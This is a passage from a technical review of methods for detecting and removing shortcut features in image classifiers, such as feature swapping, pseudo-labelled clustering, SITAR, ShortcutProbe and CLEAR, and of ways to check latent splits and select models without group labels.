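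Both remedies act only on confounders that someone has identified. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that users of MIMM-X must specify the confounders in advance, and they leave discovering unknown confounders and handling more than three to future work. Müller and Berens warn that a network may learn another shortcut when the first is removed. Networks trained on the COVID-19 X-rays relied on side markers, annotations and image borders, and labels for the patients' sex would not have prevented this.

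## Signals that replace missing shortcut labels

Without shortcut labels, a method needs another rule for identifying the shortcut. Chroma-VAE assumes that shortcuts need little capacity. Other methods look for the feature that a network learns first, the latent unit that correlates best with the class, or the features shared by different classes that a network confuses. Some rely on a person to inspect the latent units. Each rule can mistake the core feature for the shortcut, and class labels alone can't reveal the error. Some of these methods still use group labels or a specially balanced validation set to choose their settings.

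### The feature a network learns first

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, assume that shortcut features are easier to learn than task features. They train one encoder for each, using only class labels. The method depends on the few training images in which the shortcut predicts the wrong class.

1. Two linear classifiers each read both parts of the code and predict the class. The first classifier's loss updates only the shortcut encoder, and the second's updates only the task encoder.
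2. The first classifier uses a loss that favours easy images. If p is the probability it gives to the correct class, the loss is (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its normal influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%.
3. The second classifier gives each image the weight W = L₁/(L₁ + L₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the two classifiers' ordinary losses on it. Images that only the first classifier finds difficult are probably exceptions, and they get a weight close to 1.
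4. After 10,000 training steps, the method also shuffles the shortcut parts among the images in each batch. The second classifier must still predict the class of the image that supplied the task part, while the first must predict the class of the image that supplied the shortcut part.

The weight in step 3 comes from an earlier method, Learning from Failure (LfF). The shuffling, or *feature swapping*, is new. It produces the same kind of mismatched pairs that MINE uses to estimate mutual information, but uses them as extra training examples. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of the shuffled codes combine parts from different classes, even if only 1% of the original images are exceptions. The final classifier still takes both parts as input, so the method trains it to ignore the shortcut part rather than removing that part.

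Lee and colleagues wanted more varied exceptions, and an experiment on a ten-class version of coloured MNIST, in which each digit has its own colour, shows why. Accuracy on test images without this correlation was 67.2% when exceptions made up half of every batch but came from a small pool, and 78.0% when they made up only 1% of every batch but came from a pool five times as large. Rebalancing is therefore limited, because it can repeat rare images but can't make them more varied.

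The next table shows what each step added, with 1% exceptions for the digits and 0.5% for a set of face photographs. The face task was to tell young people from old, with gender as the shortcut, and its test set contained only exceptions.

| Training | Coloured digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1% | 56.9% |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Swapping from the start | 72.3% | 61.3% |
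| Swapping after 10,000 steps | 81.7% | 63.9% |

On the digits, swapping too early was slightly worse than not swapping, presumably because the shortcut part still held information about the digit's shape. Pairing that information with another digit's label would teach the classifier to ignore something useful.

Lee and colleagues also checked the split with known shortcut labels. The shortcut classifier identified the colour of the coloured digits 98.1% of the time, but it identified gender in the faces only 49.0% of the time, which is about as good as guessing. The higher accuracy on faces is therefore poor evidence that the method had separated age from gender. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is still difficult when exceptions are very scarce and the attributes are complex.

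Prior knowledge of the shortcut can work better than a general rule, but only if it is right. ReBias, an earlier method, finds colours and textures with a network that sees only small patches of an image. On coloured digits where 0.5% of the images were exceptions to the colour shortcut, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for feature swapping. On photographs where each class had its own kind of distortion, such as frost or blur, ReBias reached only 22.3%, slightly below ordinary training, while feature swapping reached 30.0%.

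### Labels inferred from a biased network

A biased network can also provide shortcut labels for a method that needs them. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto, 2022) assumes that the main clusters in the biased network's embeddings correspond to values of the shortcut.

One method first trains an ordinary classifier and computes its embeddings of the validation images. It then reduces the number of dimensions and groups the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k cluster centres. It tries between 2 and 15 clusters and keeps the number that separates the points best. Each training image then gets its nearest cluster as a *pseudo-label*. The pseudo-labels replace the missing shortcut labels when a second network is trained with EnD, a supervised method that makes embeddings less alike when images share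 a shortcut value and more alike when they share a class but not a shortcut value.

They tested this on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. The table gives accuracy on images where background colour and digit are not correlated, when the pseudo-labels come from an early or a late stage of the first network's training.

| Colour matches digit | Ordinary training | True colour labels | Pseudo-labels, epoch 10 | Pseudo-labels, epoch 80 |
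|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 52.3% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 82.2% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 74.4% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 88.1% |

When the correlation was strongest, inferred labels worked as well as true ones. With weaker correlations, the timing of the clustering mattered. The first network relied on colour mostly in early epochs and later learned more about the digits, so late clusters matched colour less accurately. At a correlation of 99.0%, labels inferred from late clusters gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training.

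Barbano and colleagues' method requires a validation set without the shortcut correlation, both to fit the clusters and to tune EnD, although they call it unsupervised. For CelebA, they built this set by drawing equal numbers from every combination of class and gender, which requires group labels. Even with this set, accuracy on exceptions in the hair-colour task was about 73%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training and 87.5% for EnD with true gender labels.

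The validation set also protects against bad pseudo-labels. Barbano and colleagues deliberately used the digit classes as pseudo-labels on the 99.5% data, which trains EnD to suppress the core feature. Accuracy stayed at 72.3% because tuning reduced the harmful term almost to zero. Random pseudo-labels lowered accuracy to 66.7%. Without a balanced validation set, the user would have no way to know that the harmful term should be reduced.

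### Pseudo-labels in a mutual information penalty

Barbano and colleagues tested their pseudo-labels only with EnD, but note that other supervised methods could use them. In principle, these methods include the penalties on mutual information.

*Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) provides related evidence. Zhao and Zhang train a network on a random 10% of the data, then keep the half of each class that it predicts most confidently. The shortcut works on most of these images, so a new network trained on them relies on it more heavily. After repeating this step, they use the last network's prediction for each training image as its shortcut label. Replacing true shortcut labels with these predictions lowered the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA, and that of DFR by 1.4 and 2.4 points.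 Both methods tolerated imperfect labels, though neither penalises information in a latent code.

How well a mutual information penalty would tolerate them depends on the kind of error. Suppose a two-valued pseudo-label is the true shortcut label with a random 10% of values flipped. For any task part z₂,

P(pseudo-label = 1 | z₂) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(shortcut = 1 | z₂)

The left-hand side is the same for every z₂ only if the right-hand side is too. Removing all information about the pseudo-label would therefore also remove all information about the true shortcut, so random errors weaken the signal but don't change the target.

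Errors that follow the class are more dangerous. If the clusters match the classes exactly, the shortcut loss would put class information into the shortcut part, and an unconditional penalty would then remove it from the task part. The conditional penalty of Seo and colleagues would be harmless here, because a pseudo-label that only repeats the class adds no information once the class is known. Inferred labels therefore seem safer with a conditional penalty, although it would not remove the real shortcut in this case either.

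### The latent unit that best predicts the class

SITAR, the method from Pal and colleagues that adds noise to the code instead of splitting it, scores each unit j by its correlation with the class label:

vⱼ = |correlation between μⱼ and y|

where μⱼ is the unit's mean for an image and y is the class label. The noise for that unit has standard deviation αvⱼ, where α sets the overall strength.

Pal and colleagues prove that adding a small amount of this noise is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to α²vⱼ² times the square of the classifier's sensitivity to unit j, plus a curvature term. Because the score is squared, a unit with a correlation of 0.72 gets about fifty times the penalty of a unit with a correlation of 0.1.

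The highest-scoring unit of a VAE trained on ColoredMNIST had a measured correlation of 0.72, and changing that unit changed the digit's colour but mostly kept its shape. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, the highest-scoring unit mainly changed apparent gender. Adding equal noise to every unit did not improve accuracy on reversed data, so it matters which units receive the noise. Removing the penalty on changes in the classifier's output also lowered accuracy to the level of ERM, although the theorem predicts some benefit from training on the noisy codes alone.

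One ColoredMNIST result suggests that the score can work even when the shortcut predicts the label less well than the task feature does. In one version of the dataset used by Pal and colleagues, colour matched the label in 70% of training images (a correlation of 0.4), while the digit class matched it in 75% (a correlation of 0.5). SITAR still scored 70.2% on reversed data, compared with 66.7% for ERM. This is probably because the VAE stores colour in one unit but spreads a digit's shape over many, each weakly correlated with the label. If so, the score detects predictive features that are stored in few units, which makes it similar to Chroma-VAE's rule.

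SITAR would then fail when the core feature is compact and the shortcut is spread out. Backgrounds in photographs are an obvious risk, and SITAR did poorly on filtered Waterbirds. It was also less accurate than ERM when there was no shortcut. With colour unrelated to the label, SITAR scored 68.8% on familiar data and ERM scored 74.4%.

Pal and colleagues got much better results by running the VAE on features from a pretrained network. Worst-group accuracy was 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, about the same as JTT. They used the standard training sets, which contain exceptions, and chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The results therefore show that the score can work on better features, but not that it works without group labels.

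### What mistaken predictions have in common

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses a network's errors to find likely shortcuts. If the network labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the two images may share a feature, such as water, that led to both predictions. The method therefore treats latent features shared by images of different classes with the same prediction as probable shortcuts.

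The method leaves the encoder of a trained network unchanged. It gathers held-out images that the network assigned to each class, both correctly and incorrectly, and learns a small set of K directions in the embedding space. Projecting an embedding v onto these directions gives Pv. Training chooses the directions so that the classifier makes the same prediction from Pv alone, while a second term keeps Pv close to v. The method then retrains the last layer to minimise

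loss on v / loss on Pv

The classifier has to predict the correct class from the whole embedding but predict it poorly from the supposed shortcut alone. This divides the embedding into Pv and a remainder, but the classifier still uses both, and the method doesn't penalise mutual information between them.

Zheng and colleagues used half of each validation set for retraining and the other half to choose settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. They gave the same data to a version of DFR that balances classes instead of groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

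| Dataset | ERM | DFR with class labels | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

Much of the improvement over ERM came from retraining the last layer on new data. Looking for shortcuts added only half a point on Waterbirds, where the validation set has balanced backgrounds within each class. It helped most on CelebA, where it added 11 points.

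The method needs informative errors. When the errors came from training images, it barely improved on ERM on Waterbirds, because the network already classified most of those images correctly. In practice, Zheng and colleagues treat the higher-loss half of each class as misclassified, so there are always some "errors" even if the network got every image right.

On CheXpert, random directions also gave better worst-group accuracy than leaving the shortcut term out. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding a shortcut, which makes it harder to know what the learned directions contain. The rule can also select a core feature instead of a shortcut. For example, a network might confuse two species because their bodies look alike. Their shared feature would then be a core feature, and teaching the classifier to do badly on it could remove evidence the classifier needs.

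### Mutual information outside the latent code

Class-conditional distribution balancing, a method from 2025, reduces mutual information by changing how much each training example counts. It takes features z from a biased network and looks for example weights that minimise

I(z;y) − H(y)

The first term makes the shortcut features less informative about the class, and the second favours equally common classes. The features stay fixed. The original method models them within each class as a single normal distribution, which Zhao and Zhang consider too simple. They replace z with the inferred shortcut label described above, so they only need to count how often each label occurs with each class.

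Suppose 1,000 images fall into two equal classes, and the inferred shortcut matches the class in 950 of them. Weighting each matching image by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each exception by 0.5/0.05, or 10, gives each group a total weight of 500. The mutual information between shortcut and class then falls from 0.71 bits to zero.

Zhao and Zhang's formula for individual images divides these weights again by the number of images with the same class and shortcut label. If the sampler follows the formula as printed, it would draw exceptions 95% of the time in this example, which would reverse the correlation and leave the mutual information at 0.71 bits. The problem is much smaller with ten classes and 5% exceptions. There, the same formula would reduce the mutual information from 2.88 to about 0.15 bits, because knowing that a colour is wrong for a digit rules out only one class in ten. Zhao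 and Zhang describe their weighting as more aggressive than balancing the groups and argue that rare examples need this because they are less varied. Some of the method's success may therefore come from emphasising exceptions, separately from any reduction in mutual information.

The method performs well for one that uses no group labels, even to choose its settings. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO with full group labels. On ten-class coloured digits with 0.5% exceptions, the method reached 89.0%, compared with 65.2% for feature swapping.

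This method identifies the shortcut through the inferred labels, not through mutual information, and those labels depend on the shortcut being what a network learns most readily. Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that this signal weakens on CelebA, where only one group is rare. The F1 score for identifying members of the smallest group was 0.47 on CelebA, compared with 0.64 on Waterbirds. This score accounts for both missed members and wrong inclusions.

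DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn proposed in 2022, trains several classifiers, called heads, on the same labelled data and penalises the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled data. If colour and digit class are unrelated in the unlabelled images, one head can follow colour and another the digit with no penalty. If the unlabelled images have the same correlation as ColoredMNIST's training set, the predictions of two such heads would share 0.12 bits, and the penalty would discourage this split. The penalty doesn't identify which head follows the shortcut, so someone still has to choose one. Neither DivDis, which separates predictors, nor class-conditional balancing, which reweights data, divides a latent code into a shortcut part and a task part.

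Adnan and colleagues (2022) use mutual information only for monitoring. They track how much information a network's representation keeps about its input, to find when in training the network begins to rely on a shortcut. A low value could mean that the network keeps little besides a compact shortcut, but a compact core feature could produce the same value.

On training data, the mutual information between a network's predictions and a known shortcut hardly distinguishes a network that uses the shortcut from one that doesn't. Suppose colour matches digit in 99% of the images, and a network classifies every coloured digit correctly by its shape. By a formula from Barbano and colleagues, the mutual information between its predictions and the colour is 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. A network that used only colour would score 1. Barbano and colleagues conclude that even a small balanced validation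 set is very important.

### When the predictive feature counts as the core

Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), in *CLEAR*, use class labels in the opposite way. They also divide a VAE's code into two blocks without shortcut labels, but they put whatever predicts the class, which they call "content", in the task block. The other block is for "style", meaning features that they expect to be unrelated to the class in a large and representative dataset.

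The loss adds two terms to the VAE loss. A *contrastive* term makes the task parts of images from the same class more alike and those of images from different classes less alike. A *pair-switching* term does the reverse for the shortcut part z₁, so that z₁ carries little information about the class. This directly targets I(z₁;y), the mutual information between the shortcut part and the class, without needing a second network to estimate it.

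Sun and colleagues support pair-switching with a proof that its loss is always greater than I(z₁;y) − ln N, where N is the batch size. This bound guarantees very little. With ten classes, I(z₁;y) is at most 2.3 nats, while ln N is already 4.9 for a batch of 128, so the bound is negative. Since the loss is never negative, the inequality holds even if the shortcut part reveals the class completely. A simulation with three normal distributions is better evidence, because the loss falls as the estimated mutual information falls.

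A shortcut, by definition, predicts the class in the training data, but CLEAR requires the shortcut part to hold no information about the class label. In ColoredMNIST, that part therefore cannot hold the colour. The decoder still needs the colour to rebuild the image, so training would tend to put it in the task part, where the contrastive term also rewards it. Chroma-VAE also uses class labels, but to draw colour into the shortcut part. CLEAR's rule suits variation that is only weakly related to the class, such as handwriting style, but not strong shortcuts.

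The measure that Sun and colleagues use to evaluate splits has the same bias. Their *grouped mutual information gap* is

[average I(unit;y) over the task part − average I(unit;y) over the shortcut part] / H(y)

The gap ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values are supposed to indicate a better split. In a hypothetical ColoredMNIST code with one unit for colour and one for digit class, the intended split, with colour in the shortcut part, has a gap of 0.19 − 0.53 = −0.34. Swapping the two units gives the wrong split a higher score, +0.34. The gap measures where the class information is but does not measure the shortcut. It is also computed one unit at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of units provides.

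On MNIST digits with added visual effects such as stripes and zigzags, CLEAR had a gap of 0.305. The gap was 0.265 without pair-switching and zero for a β-VAE with neither pair-switching nor the contrastive term, so most of it came from the contrastive term. Values of β above 1 limited the gap, whereas SITAR needs a β of at least 1.

Sun and colleagues also tested variants that replace pair-switching with an explicit penalty on the mutual information between the two parts of the latent representation. One uses CLUB, another uses a related upper bound, and a third uses a discriminator to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. None of these variants needs shortcut labels.

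An ordinary network had an AUROC of 71.3% on the new hospitals in Camelyon17. CLEAR reached 83.2% with pair-switching, the simpler term, and less with the explicit penalties: 78.8% with the discriminator and 75.7% with CLUB.

The CLUB variant's results also depended on which part its second network predicted. Sun and colleagues found a reasonable split when the network predicted the shortcut part from the task part, but a gap of zero when it predicted the task part from the shortcut part. In theory, the direction should make no difference because mutual information is symmetric. Even in the direction that worked, the contrastive term determined what went into the task part, so a shortcut could still end up there.

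## Checking a split without group labels

When class labels alone determine what goes into each part of the code, a shortcut can end up in the task part without raising the training loss, so researchers have to check the split after training. They do this by decoding each part into images, by editing the input and measuring how the code changes, or by training another classifier to look for leakage. Some of these checks need only a decoder and a person to look at the results, while others require the user to know the shortcut or have labels for it. Developers may also use group labels to choose the settings of a method that was trained without them.

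### Partial reconstructions

Yang and colleagues inspect Chroma-VAE's split by keeping one part of an image's code, replacing the other part with random noise and decoding the result. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the shortcut part and the task part, D is the decoder and ε is standard normal noise, the two *partial reconstructions* are

x̃₁ = D(μ₁, ε), which keeps the shortcut part

x̃₂ = D(ε, μ₂), which keeps the task part

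Drawing new noise many times is a way to check the split without group labels. Each draw gives a different image, and a feature that stays the same across many draws probably comes from the part that was kept.

Yang and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a blond person with the blue patch. When they kept the shortcut part, the decoder produced varied faces with different hair colours, all with the patch. When they kept the task part, the faces closely resembled the original, including the blond hair. None of the published faces decoded from the task part contains a patch, but they write that patches "can occur with small probability".

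A patch can reappear without leakage, because the noise acts as a random shortcut part and some random shortcut parts will stand for "patch". If the noise resembles real codes, patches should reappear about as often as they occur in the training data. About 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond, and 90% of the blond examples received a patch, so the expected rate would be about 13%. A better test would compare the rates for originals with and without a patch, which should be the same if the task part is clean. Yang and colleagues don't report these rates, so their images can't rule out a small amount of leakage.

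A reconstruction can also look right to a person but lack the details needed for a diagnosis. When the decoder kept the task part, its X-ray images resembled the original most around the centre, where signs of pneumonia would be, but the classifier that used this part was poor at detecting pneumonia.

Inspection can also miss a trace of the shortcut that is much smaller than the noise in the codes. The decoder is unlikely to respond to such a trace, but the second classifier could still use it.

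Yang and colleagues suggest that partial reconstructions could also reveal an unknown shortcut, if someone looks for traits that stay constant when the decoder keeps one part. That person would still have to decide whether a constant trait is a shortcut or a core feature.

### Heatmaps

Grad-CAM heatmaps don't require a decoder or group labels. Yang and colleagues made one for each part of the code, using the gradients of μ₁ and μ₂. On an image with the blue patch, the shortcut part was most sensitive to pixels around the patch, while the task part was sensitive to pixels elsewhere, including some of the hair.

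A few good heatmaps don't prove that a model avoids a shortcut. Delzer and Bender point out that some images don't contain the shortcut, and a model that relies on it can look sound on those images. If the shortcut appears in one image in twenty, someone who inspects heatmaps for twenty random images has a 36% chance of seeing no image with the shortcut.

Heatmaps also show where a network finds information but not what the information is. In ColoredMNIST, colour and shape occupy the same pixels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) leaves coloured digits out of its heatmaps for a similar reason, since colour is a global property and not a region a map can highlight. Its heatmaps were more informative on Waterbirds, where bird and background occupy different pixels. The method sorts images into "easy" and "hard" branches by whether the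 network classified them correctly at an earlier stage. For waterbirds, heatmaps for the easy branch highlighted the water, and those for the hard branch highlighted the bird.

Clustering many heatmaps can help with both problems. Spectral Relevance Analysis, the tool that Delzer and Bender used to infer group labels, can cluster maps from deeper layers of the network, where colour and shape may occupy separate channels. In their illustration, half the handwritten zeros are red and the rest are white. The maps form two clusters, one for zeros that the network recognises by colour and one for zeros it recognises by shape. A person still has to interpret the clusters.

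### Changing the shortcut in the image

If the shortcut is known, one can change it and measure what happens to the code. Yang and colleagues made a copy of the ColoredMNIST training set in which every image had the other colour. For each unit i of the code, they calculated

average over all images of |μᵢ(x) − μᵢ(x′)|

where x is the original image and x′ is the recoloured one. The units in the task part moved less than those in the shortcut part. This covers the whole dataset and gives a number for each unit, which makes it less subjective than looking at reconstructions. It doesn't need a colour label for each image, because a program can swap red and green automatically, but someone has to know that colour is the shortcut.

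A unit that barely moves can still reveal the colour perfectly, so the size of a movement can understate how much information the unit carries. Dividing each movement by the unit's spread among images of the same colour would correct for this.

Small movements can also add up across units. If recolouring moves each of the 24 units in the task part by half of its standard deviation among images of the same colour, and the units are independent and normally distributed, a classifier can identify the colour 60% of the time from one unit and 89% of the time from all 24.

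Natural photographs are harder to edit. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are easy to replace because the birds were pasted onto them, but changing a person's apparent gender without changing the hair would probably require a generative model. That model might have learned the same correlation between gender and hair.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that such tests generally require domain expertise to choose the right change. It also describes an automatic alternative, which removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time and measures the effect on the model's loss. This can reveal that a network depends on a narrow band even if no one has identified a shortcut beforehand. However, that band might contain a core feature, such as the texture of a bird's feathers, rather than a shortcut.

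### Probing the task part for leakage

A *probe* is a classifier that learns to predict the shortcut from the task part while the encoder stays frozen. It needs shortcut labels for the images used to train and test it. A successful probe proves leakage on balanced data and also gives a minimum amount. If the two values of the shortcut are equally common and the probe has accuracy a, then

I(z₂; shortcut) ≥ 1 − H(a)

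In the comparison by Müller and Berens, a probe correctly identified sex from the ERM network's task part for 85% of X-rays in a balanced set, which implies at least 0.39 bits of leakage. At 50% accuracy, the formula gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for every code. Chance accuracy therefore shows only that this particular probe failed and doesn't rule out the shortcut.

Another kind of probe might succeed. Suppose two units of the task part have the same sign for red images and opposite signs for green ones, while each unit is positive half the time for either colour. A linear probe would do poorly, but a small neural network could learn the rule. A nearest-neighbour probe, such as the one Müller and Berens used, can miss a faint colour signal that a linear probe would find. It makes sense to put all units on the same scale and then try several probes. One can also add a weak colour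 signal to the task part and check that the probes detect it.

When the shortcut and the task label are correlated, the task part can seem to contain the shortcut even if it doesn't. In ColoredMNIST, colour and digit class agree in 70% of the training images, so a probe could guess the colour correctly 70% of the time from a task part that contained only the digit class. On a balanced test set, where colour and digit class are unrelated, the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%.

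The probe's training data should be balanced too. Otherwise the probe may learn to infer colour from the digit and ignore colour information that is also in the code. It would then score close to chance on the balanced test set and miss the leakage.

Delzer and Bender give similar advice for *concept activation vectors*, which represent a feature as a direction in the latent code. One way to find such a direction is to train a linear classifier to separate images with a confounder from those without it. They recommend using images from a single class, because the direction could otherwise mix the confounder with core features.

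Balancing the backgrounds within a class can leave very little data. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, only 56 are on land, so a probe that always predicted "water" would be right 95% of the time. Taking equal numbers from both backgrounds would leave 112 images. If half of these were used for testing, the 95% margin of error around chance accuracy would be about 13 percentage points.

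### Group labels in model selection

Group labels can easily re-enter a method that trains without them, as they do in Han and Zou's GIC. Their results table lists GIC among the methods that don't require group labels, but this refers only to labels used for training. They choose the number of training epochs by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, as JTT also does. The group-inference stage doesn't need group labels, because its parameters can be set by watching two loss terms, but the final accuracy figures depend on those labels.

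Yang and colleagues say that group labels are "technically necessary" for tuning Chroma-VAE but that they could usually manage without them. If the shortcut is known, they recommend increasing the size of the code until whole images reconstruct well, then using partial reconstructions to choose how much of the code to give to the shortcut part. If the shortcut is unknown, they say average accuracy is typically enough for tuning because worst-group accuracy isn't very sensitive to these two settings. They also say that most small shares for the shortcut part work.

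Their published test of block sizes supports only part of this. It covers codes of 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, with a quarter, half or three quarters of each code in the shortcut part. For each of the twelve combinations, the test includes partial reconstructions of a single image, a green 6, but no accuracies. The images support choosing the sizes by inspection when colour is the known shortcut, but they don't show how much worst-group accuracy varies with block size. Outside ColoredMNIST, the experiments always put half of the code in the shortcut part, so they provide little evidence about small shortcut shares on photographs.

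Selecting a model by average accuracy can also lead to the wrong choice if the validation data contain the shortcut. On ColoredMNIST data with the training correlation, the classifiers that relied on colour scored between 87.8% and 89.7%, while Chroma-VAE's second classifier scored 72.5%. A block size that let colour leak into the task part would probably raise average accuracy, so a user who wanted the highest score would choose it. Average accuracy would work on balanced data, where a classifier that relied on colour would score 50% and one that relied on the digit could reach 75%.

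Recent methods use other criteria, but the make-up of the validation set still matters. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) chooses models by worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels. It also lists results for an earlier method, BAM, with and without group labels in validation. Worst-group accuracy was 71.2% with them and 70.8% without them on pairs of sentences, and 79.3% in both cases on toxic comments. This suggests that missing group labels sometimes cost little. The results on Waterbirds are less informative, because its validation set is already balanced by background within each class:

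| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time in each class on data with the training proportions, but only 50% of the time on this validation set. A user could therefore reject it based on either average accuracy or worst-class accuracy, neither of which uses group labels. But the dataset's makers had to know the backgrounds to balance the set, and a user who doesn't know what the shortcut is couldn't balance a set this way.

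CelebA is a stricter test because its validation set has almost the same proportions as its training set. Only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set are men, so a model that misclassified all the blond men would lose just 6 points of accuracy on the blond class. The method in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* still reached 84.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 47.2% for ERM. Worst-class accuracy can therefore be a usable criterion on unbalanced data, although the method also retrains its last layer on class-balanced samples, which may account for much of the improvement.

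Garg and colleagues instead use a *pseudo worst-group accuracy*. They group validation images by whether the network assigns them to its easy or hard branch, then take the lowest group accuracy. This relies on most of the network's early errors being exceptions to the shortcut. They calculate that 72% of its errors will be exceptions if the shortcut matches the class in 95% of images and the network's predictions match the shortcut 98% of the time. By the same formula, the share falls to 32% if the predictions match the shortcut only 90% of the time.

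They report that this score closely tracked true worst-group accuracy, and their method reached 86.1% on CelebA. They acknowledge that it can fail if the features of the rare groups are easy to learn, or if the score falls faster than the true figure. Their validation sets for Waterbirds and coloured digits did not contain the training correlation, so CelebA is again the more relevant evidence.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) selects models for one variant of its method by average validation accuracy on Waterbirds, without group labels. The paper says that this can work well when the validation data are representative of the test data. A hospital that takes its validation images from the same scanners as its training images can't assume that they are representative of images from elsewhere.

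### A model may move to another shortcut

Even a properly balanced test covers only the shortcuts its makers knew about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises the usual practice of testing a method on data that lacks one shortcut. Good accuracy on such data shows that the model avoids that shortcut, but not that it relies on core features, because removing one shortcut can lead a model to use another.

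For example, suppose most of the waterbird photographs in a collection came from one photographer, whose camera made them slightly sharper. Sharpness would still be linked to class after the backgrounds were balanced. A model that switched from background to sharpness could then do well in all four groups, and its worst-group accuracy would look like evidence that it had learned to recognise birds. A probe for background would not reveal the reliance on sharpness either.

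### What a user without labels can do

A user who has only class labels could combine the checks in this order:

1. Reconstruct whole images from the full code and ask someone who knows the task whether the important details are visible. If they aren't, the image model needs improvement before the split is worth checking.
2. Make partial reconstructions of many images from each class, with several draws of noise for each. Note which features stay constant, and choose the block sizes at this stage instead of picking the highest average accuracy.
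3. Within each class, train a probe to predict the first classifier's output from the task part. This requires no shortcut labels. Success shows that the two parts share information beyond the class label, although a natural correlation within the class could also explain it.
4. If the reconstructions suggest a particular shortcut, change it in the images where possible and measure how the code moves. Then label a few hundred images for that feature, balance them and try several probes.
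5. Test the final classifier on class-labelled images from another source, such as a different hospital, that played no part in tuning. A large drop in accuracy could mean that the classifier still uses a shortcut, even one that nobody has identified, but a change in image quality could also cause it.

A split can pass all five checks and still be wrong. The two sources may share a shortcut that nobody noticed, or the task part may contain a trace of the shortcut too weak for the probes to find. The user may also have mistaken a core feature for a shortcut when looking at the reconstructions, so a clean split would remove the wrong feature.

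## Whether data alone can show which feature is spurious

Even when a method separates the two sets of features perfectly, the user must still decide which set to keep. Class-labelled data can't settle that choice, which requires either information from outside the dataset or an assumption about what shortcuts are like. The mathematical arguments for this limit are hard to dispute, so most of the disagreement is about how much it matters in practice, where the assumption that shortcuts are simpler than core features often seems to hold.

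### The same photographs for two tasks

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a feature as spurious only in relation to a task. If someone wanted a model trained on Waterbirds to decide by habitat instead of by the bird, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's body the spurious one.

The same training file could be used to classify birds or habitats. Bird and background disagree in 240 of its 4,795 images. To someone who wants to classify birds, these images are the rare groups. To someone who reads the two classes as "water habitat" and "land habitat", they are the 5% of images with wrong labels. Every quantity that can be computed from the file, including the mutual information between background and label, is the same in both cases, but the first person should discard the background features and the second should discard the bird features.

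Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, so the bird isn't necessarily the core feature just because it predicts the label perfectly here and the background doesn't. General knowledge helps people guess which task the dataset's makers had in mind, but that knowledge isn't in the data.

### Two processes behind one dataset

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that the ambiguity remains even if the core feature is defined by cause and effect instead of by the user's wishes. They call the direct causes of the label *invariant features* and treat the other predictive features as spurious. The data come from several *environments*, meaning different conditions of collection, such as different hospitals. The causes relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label can vary. The learner receives all the examples mixed together,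 with no record of which environment each came from.

By the theorem, for any such mixture there is a second process that generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different invariant features. At least one of the second process's invariant features is spurious in the first. More data can't show which process generated the data, because the distributions are identical.

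The proof relies on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in any order. If v is the invariant feature, s the spurious one and y the label, then

p(v) p(y|v) p(s|v,y) = p(s) p(y|s) p(v|s,y)

The two sides describe different processes that produce the same data. The left-hand process draws v, generates the label from v with some noise, and then adds s. The right-hand process starts with s as the cause.

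Lin and colleagues illustrate this with the two-environment version of ColoredMNIST. In the first process, the digit class causes the label and matches it 75% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second process, colour causes the label and matches it 85% of the time, while the digit class matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. When the two environments are mixed equally, the digit class matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time under both processes.

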